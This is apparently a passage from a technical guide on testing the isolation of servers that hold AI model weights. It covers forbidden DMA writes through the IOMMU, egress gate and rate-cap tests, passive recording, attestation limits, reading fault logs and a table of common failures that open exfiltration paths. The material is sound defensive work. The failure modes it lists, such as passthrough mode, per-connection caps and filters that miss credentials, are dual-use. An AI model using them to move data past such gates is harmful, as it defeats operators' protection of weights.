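To test the live settings, the tester reserves a page of host memory outside the accelerator's permitted regions and fills it with a known pattern. The tester must also check that the page's physical address does not have the same value as one of the accelerator's permitted device addresses. A test version of the accelerator's driver then has the accelerator write a marker, such as a random 32-byte string, to the staging buffer and try to write another to the reserved page. The second write uses the page's physical address, which would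 reach the page in passthrough mode.

| Marker in staging buffer | Reserved page | Fault record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Unchanged | Names the accelerator and the address | The IOMMU blocked this write |
| Arrives | Changed | None | The path is open |
| Arrives | Unchanged | None | Unclear: the write may have gone elsewhere, or fault reporting may be broken |
| Missing | Unchanged | None | The accelerator may never have tried to write, so the test needs repair |

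The tester repeats the attempt on the first page after the staging buffer, on a reserved page in the outgoing area, and on a page that the driver has just unmapped. The accelerator's writes are only one row of the inventory, so the tester should also use the network card and the drive in turn to attempt to read a marked block of accelerator memory. Afterwards, the tester removes the test driver because that driver can direct the accelerator to any address.

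### Connecting to a forbidden address

The test address should belong to a machine the operator runs outside the protected zone and should not appear in any rule. An address on a block list would test only that entry, not whether the gate denies all traffic the operator has not specifically allowed, as NIST's control SC-7(5) calls for.

This test needs two controls. The same program must be able to reach an approved destination through the gate, and a machine with no gate must be able to reach the test address. Otherwise, a broken program or a switched-off test machine would look like a successful block.

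The tester should try to send forbidden traffic from the host, any virtual machines, the management controller, and the accelerator if it can make its own network requests. Each attempt should use both IPv4 and IPv6, because a rule written for one may not cover the other. The flow records in Cisco's laboratory include the policy behind each decision, and a tester with such a record can confirm that the intended rule dropped the packet. A packet stopped only by a missing route would get through once someone repaired the route.

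A cap on outbound volume needs its own test. The tester sends as much as possible through one approved connection, then through a hundred at once, and the total rate should be the same both times. If a limit of 1.6 Mbit/s applied to each connection separately, a hundred connections could carry 160 Mbit/s, and one terabyte of weights could leave in about 14 hours instead of 58 days.

The tester then gives the gate more output than it can check, stops the checking program and fills the log, in turn. Under NIST's control SC-7(18), the failure of a boundary device must not lead to an unauthorised release, so no marker should appear on the wire during any of these failures. Cisco's team had not yet deliberately caused failures of this kind.

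### Recording traffic independently

The recording should come from a passive splitter on each cable. Recording software on the host would miss RDMA traffic, and a DPU's own counters come from the component under test. A full 100-gigabit link would produce 45 TB of recordings an hour, so testing is easier on a server with no other work. A link capped at 1.6 Mbit/s produces only 720 MB an hour.

If each path has a different marker, any marker in the recording identifies the path it took. The tester should also use several kinds of marker to check the gate's content filter. In one of Cisco's tests, the filter caught text formatted like a US Social Security number but let through a made-up password and access key, because it had detectors for personal data but none for credentials. If the engineers had tried only the Social Security format, they would have recorded a pass.

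Encryption can hide a marker from the search. The tester can decrypt test sessions by running the receiving end, but may be unable to read other traffic. The tester should therefore match every packet to an entry in the gate's log or to known background traffic, such as the messages machines use to find each other's addresses. A packet that matches neither counts as a failure, even if nobody can read it.

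### Blocked attempts and attestation as evidence

A blocked attempt shows that one path was closed when the tester tried it, but no number of blocked attempts can rule out other paths. Only the inventory can support the claim that none exist, through the search for a route that avoids the gate. The recording partly checks the inventory, because a marker that reaches the wire by an unlisted path reveals a missing entry. But a clean recording covers only the paths that carried traffic during the test.

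Attestation shows which firmware, software and settings a component had loaded, but not that they were correct. A DPU whose only rule allows all traffic can produce a valid attestation of that rule. If the builder supplies both the rules and the expected values used to check them, a match shows only that the DPU loaded what the builder intended. The tester should therefore review the rules and calculate the expected values independently.

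A component's attestation also covers only what that component measures. A DPU's report would not normally include the IOMMU tables that the host fills in later, or a second network card in the same server.

Attestation is most useful for connecting the acceptance test to later operation. The tester saves the attestation report from the configuration that passed. If a later report matches it, the measured parts are still the same, but if the report differs, the earlier pass no longer applies.

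### Reading a fault record

The following record is a constructed example in the format of the Intel samples in the Linux kernel documentation. It concerns the 64 MiB staging buffer from the earlier example, which starts at device address 1 GiB. In the log's hexadecimal notation, the buffer runs from 40000000 to 43ffffff.

```
DMAR:[DMA Write] Request device [41:00.0] fault addr 44000000
DMAR:[fault reason 05] PTE Write access is not set
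```

| Part of the record | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|
| DMA Write | The device tried to change memory |
| 41:00.0 | The request came from bus 41, device 0, function 0, which the inventory lists as the first GPU |
| 44000000 | The target was the first page after the staging buffer |
| Fault reason 05 | The IOMMU's tables do not allow the device to write there |

AMD's records use a different layout, with a domain number as well as an address. The Linux kernel documentation shows two AMD samples, and one of them includes the domain but not the device. Operators of AMD servers should therefore keep a list of which accelerator belongs to which domain.

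The fault log does not include the data that the device tried to write or the program that requested the write. A tester therefore cannot find an attempt by searching the log for a marker in the data, and should instead use a different address for each attempt and note the time.

### Driver bug or attempted breach

In the constructed example, the address is right after the buffer, which suggests that a result was too long, a common kind of bug. *Linux IOMMU Support*, an older guide to Intel's hardware in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that Linux sets aside guard pages with each mapping to catch such overruns. An operator who assigns device addresses by hand should leave a similar gap. Without one, an overrun could continue into the next permitted region without causing a fault.

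Other bugs also cause faults at characteristic addresses. If a driver withdraws permission before the accelerator has finished, the faults fall in a region that was valid a moment earlier. If a driver mistakenly gives the accelerator physical addresses, the faults match the physical locations of the driver's own buffers. A bug often recurs on every server of the same type that runs the same job and driver version.

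A fault is more suspicious if its address matches the physical location of the outgoing area or the network card's queues, which the accelerator's driver has no reason to use. A series of faults that moves steadily through memory may be a search for an opening. Faults are also suspicious if they occur on only one of several identical servers running the same job, or if they follow an unexplained change of settings.

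None of these signs is conclusive, because an intruder can exploit a driver bug or imitate one. Whether the signs point to a bug or a breach, the operator should first stop releasing output, save the logs and settings, and cut off the accelerator. The operator should then run the same job with the same driver on a clean server. If the fault recurs there, a bug is the most likely explanation, though someone may still have been exploiting it. If it does not recur, the operator should investigate a breach, although bugs that depend on timing can be hard to reproduce.

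Fault records should go to another machine immediately, because an intruder who controls the host can erase them. Linux limits how many fault messages it prints in a short time, so frequent faults from a harmless bug can hide a serious fault. Operators should therefore fix even harmless bugs that cause faults instead of ignoring them.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
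| IOMMU left in passthrough mode | A marker reaches the reserved page and causes no fault | Turn on remapping for the accelerator, restart, and repeat the write tests |
| Firmware update resets access control services (ACS) | The network card can read GPU memory again, and transfers between them may be faster than before | Restore the settings, and have the server check them at every start before devices can use DMA |
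| Second network card | A PCIe function or an active switch port has no entry in the inventory | Disconnect and remove the card, find out who installed it, and check what it sent |
| Host regains control of the DPU | The DPU accepts a harmless administration command from the host that it should refuse | Disconnect the server, restore the restrictions from outside the host, then check the attestation and the rules |
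| Stale mappings | A marker reaches a page that the driver has just unmapped | Switch to strict mode, or keep the buffer mapped and never reuse its pages while the service runs |
| Gate lets traffic through when overloaded | Markers or unlogged packets appear on the wire during the overload test | Remove the bypass, and make the gate drop whatever it cannot check |
| Rate rule applies to each connection | The total rate rises with the number of connections | Use one counter for all outgoing traffic, and repeat the test with many connections |

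After any of these failures, the operator also has to consider what data may have left since the last successful test. Independent recordings from that period would help, but an operator who records only during tests will not have them.

Most of the failures in the table cause no fault or error during normal work. A correctly configured server also produces almost no faults, so a log with few faults does not show whether the IOMMU is working or in passthrough mode. A simple remedy is to schedule one forbidden write to the reserved page every day. If the expected fault record does not reach the monitoring system, either the IOMMU or the reporting has stopped working.

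Reporting can also fail silently. Cisco's team found that searches for attacks run without errors but return nothing if the account running them cannot read the relevant data. One of its two clusters deliberately sent no logs to the central system, to save capacity, and the case study warns that someone could later mistake such a gap for a fault. Treating the missing logs as a sign that nothing happened would be more dangerous.

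### When to test again

NIST lets each organisation decide how often to run exfiltration tests, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues repeats the testing requirement without setting a frequency. The Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) sets a frequency of once a year or after any significant change.

Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed. A new driver may map memory differently, so the tester should repeat the write tests. A firmware update can reset ACS or the DPU's mode, so the tester should run the full test again from a cold start. After someone adds a card, cable or server, the tester has to update the inventory and search it again for routes around the gate before testing the new paths. After a change to the gate's rules, limits or checking program, the tester should repeat the connection, content, overload and rate tests.

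Temporary exceptions are changes too. For external telecommunications services, NIST asks organisations to record the reason for each exception to their traffic rules and how long it will last, and to remove the exception when it is no longer needed. This practice would also suit a bypass such as the one in Cisco's laboratory. The operator should test the gate when the bypass opens, to see what it exposes, and again after it closes.

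A yearly test is too infrequent on its own, because a path that opened the next day could stay open for a year. Even daily tests would not protect weights behind an uncapped 100-gigabit link, because a theft could finish within minutes. The operator should therefore automate a short version of the test and run it whenever a server starts. The server would compare its settings with the approved ones, attempt one forbidden write and one forbidden connection, and report the results to a separate machine. That machine would hold the keys to the weights and private data and release them only after all three checks passed.
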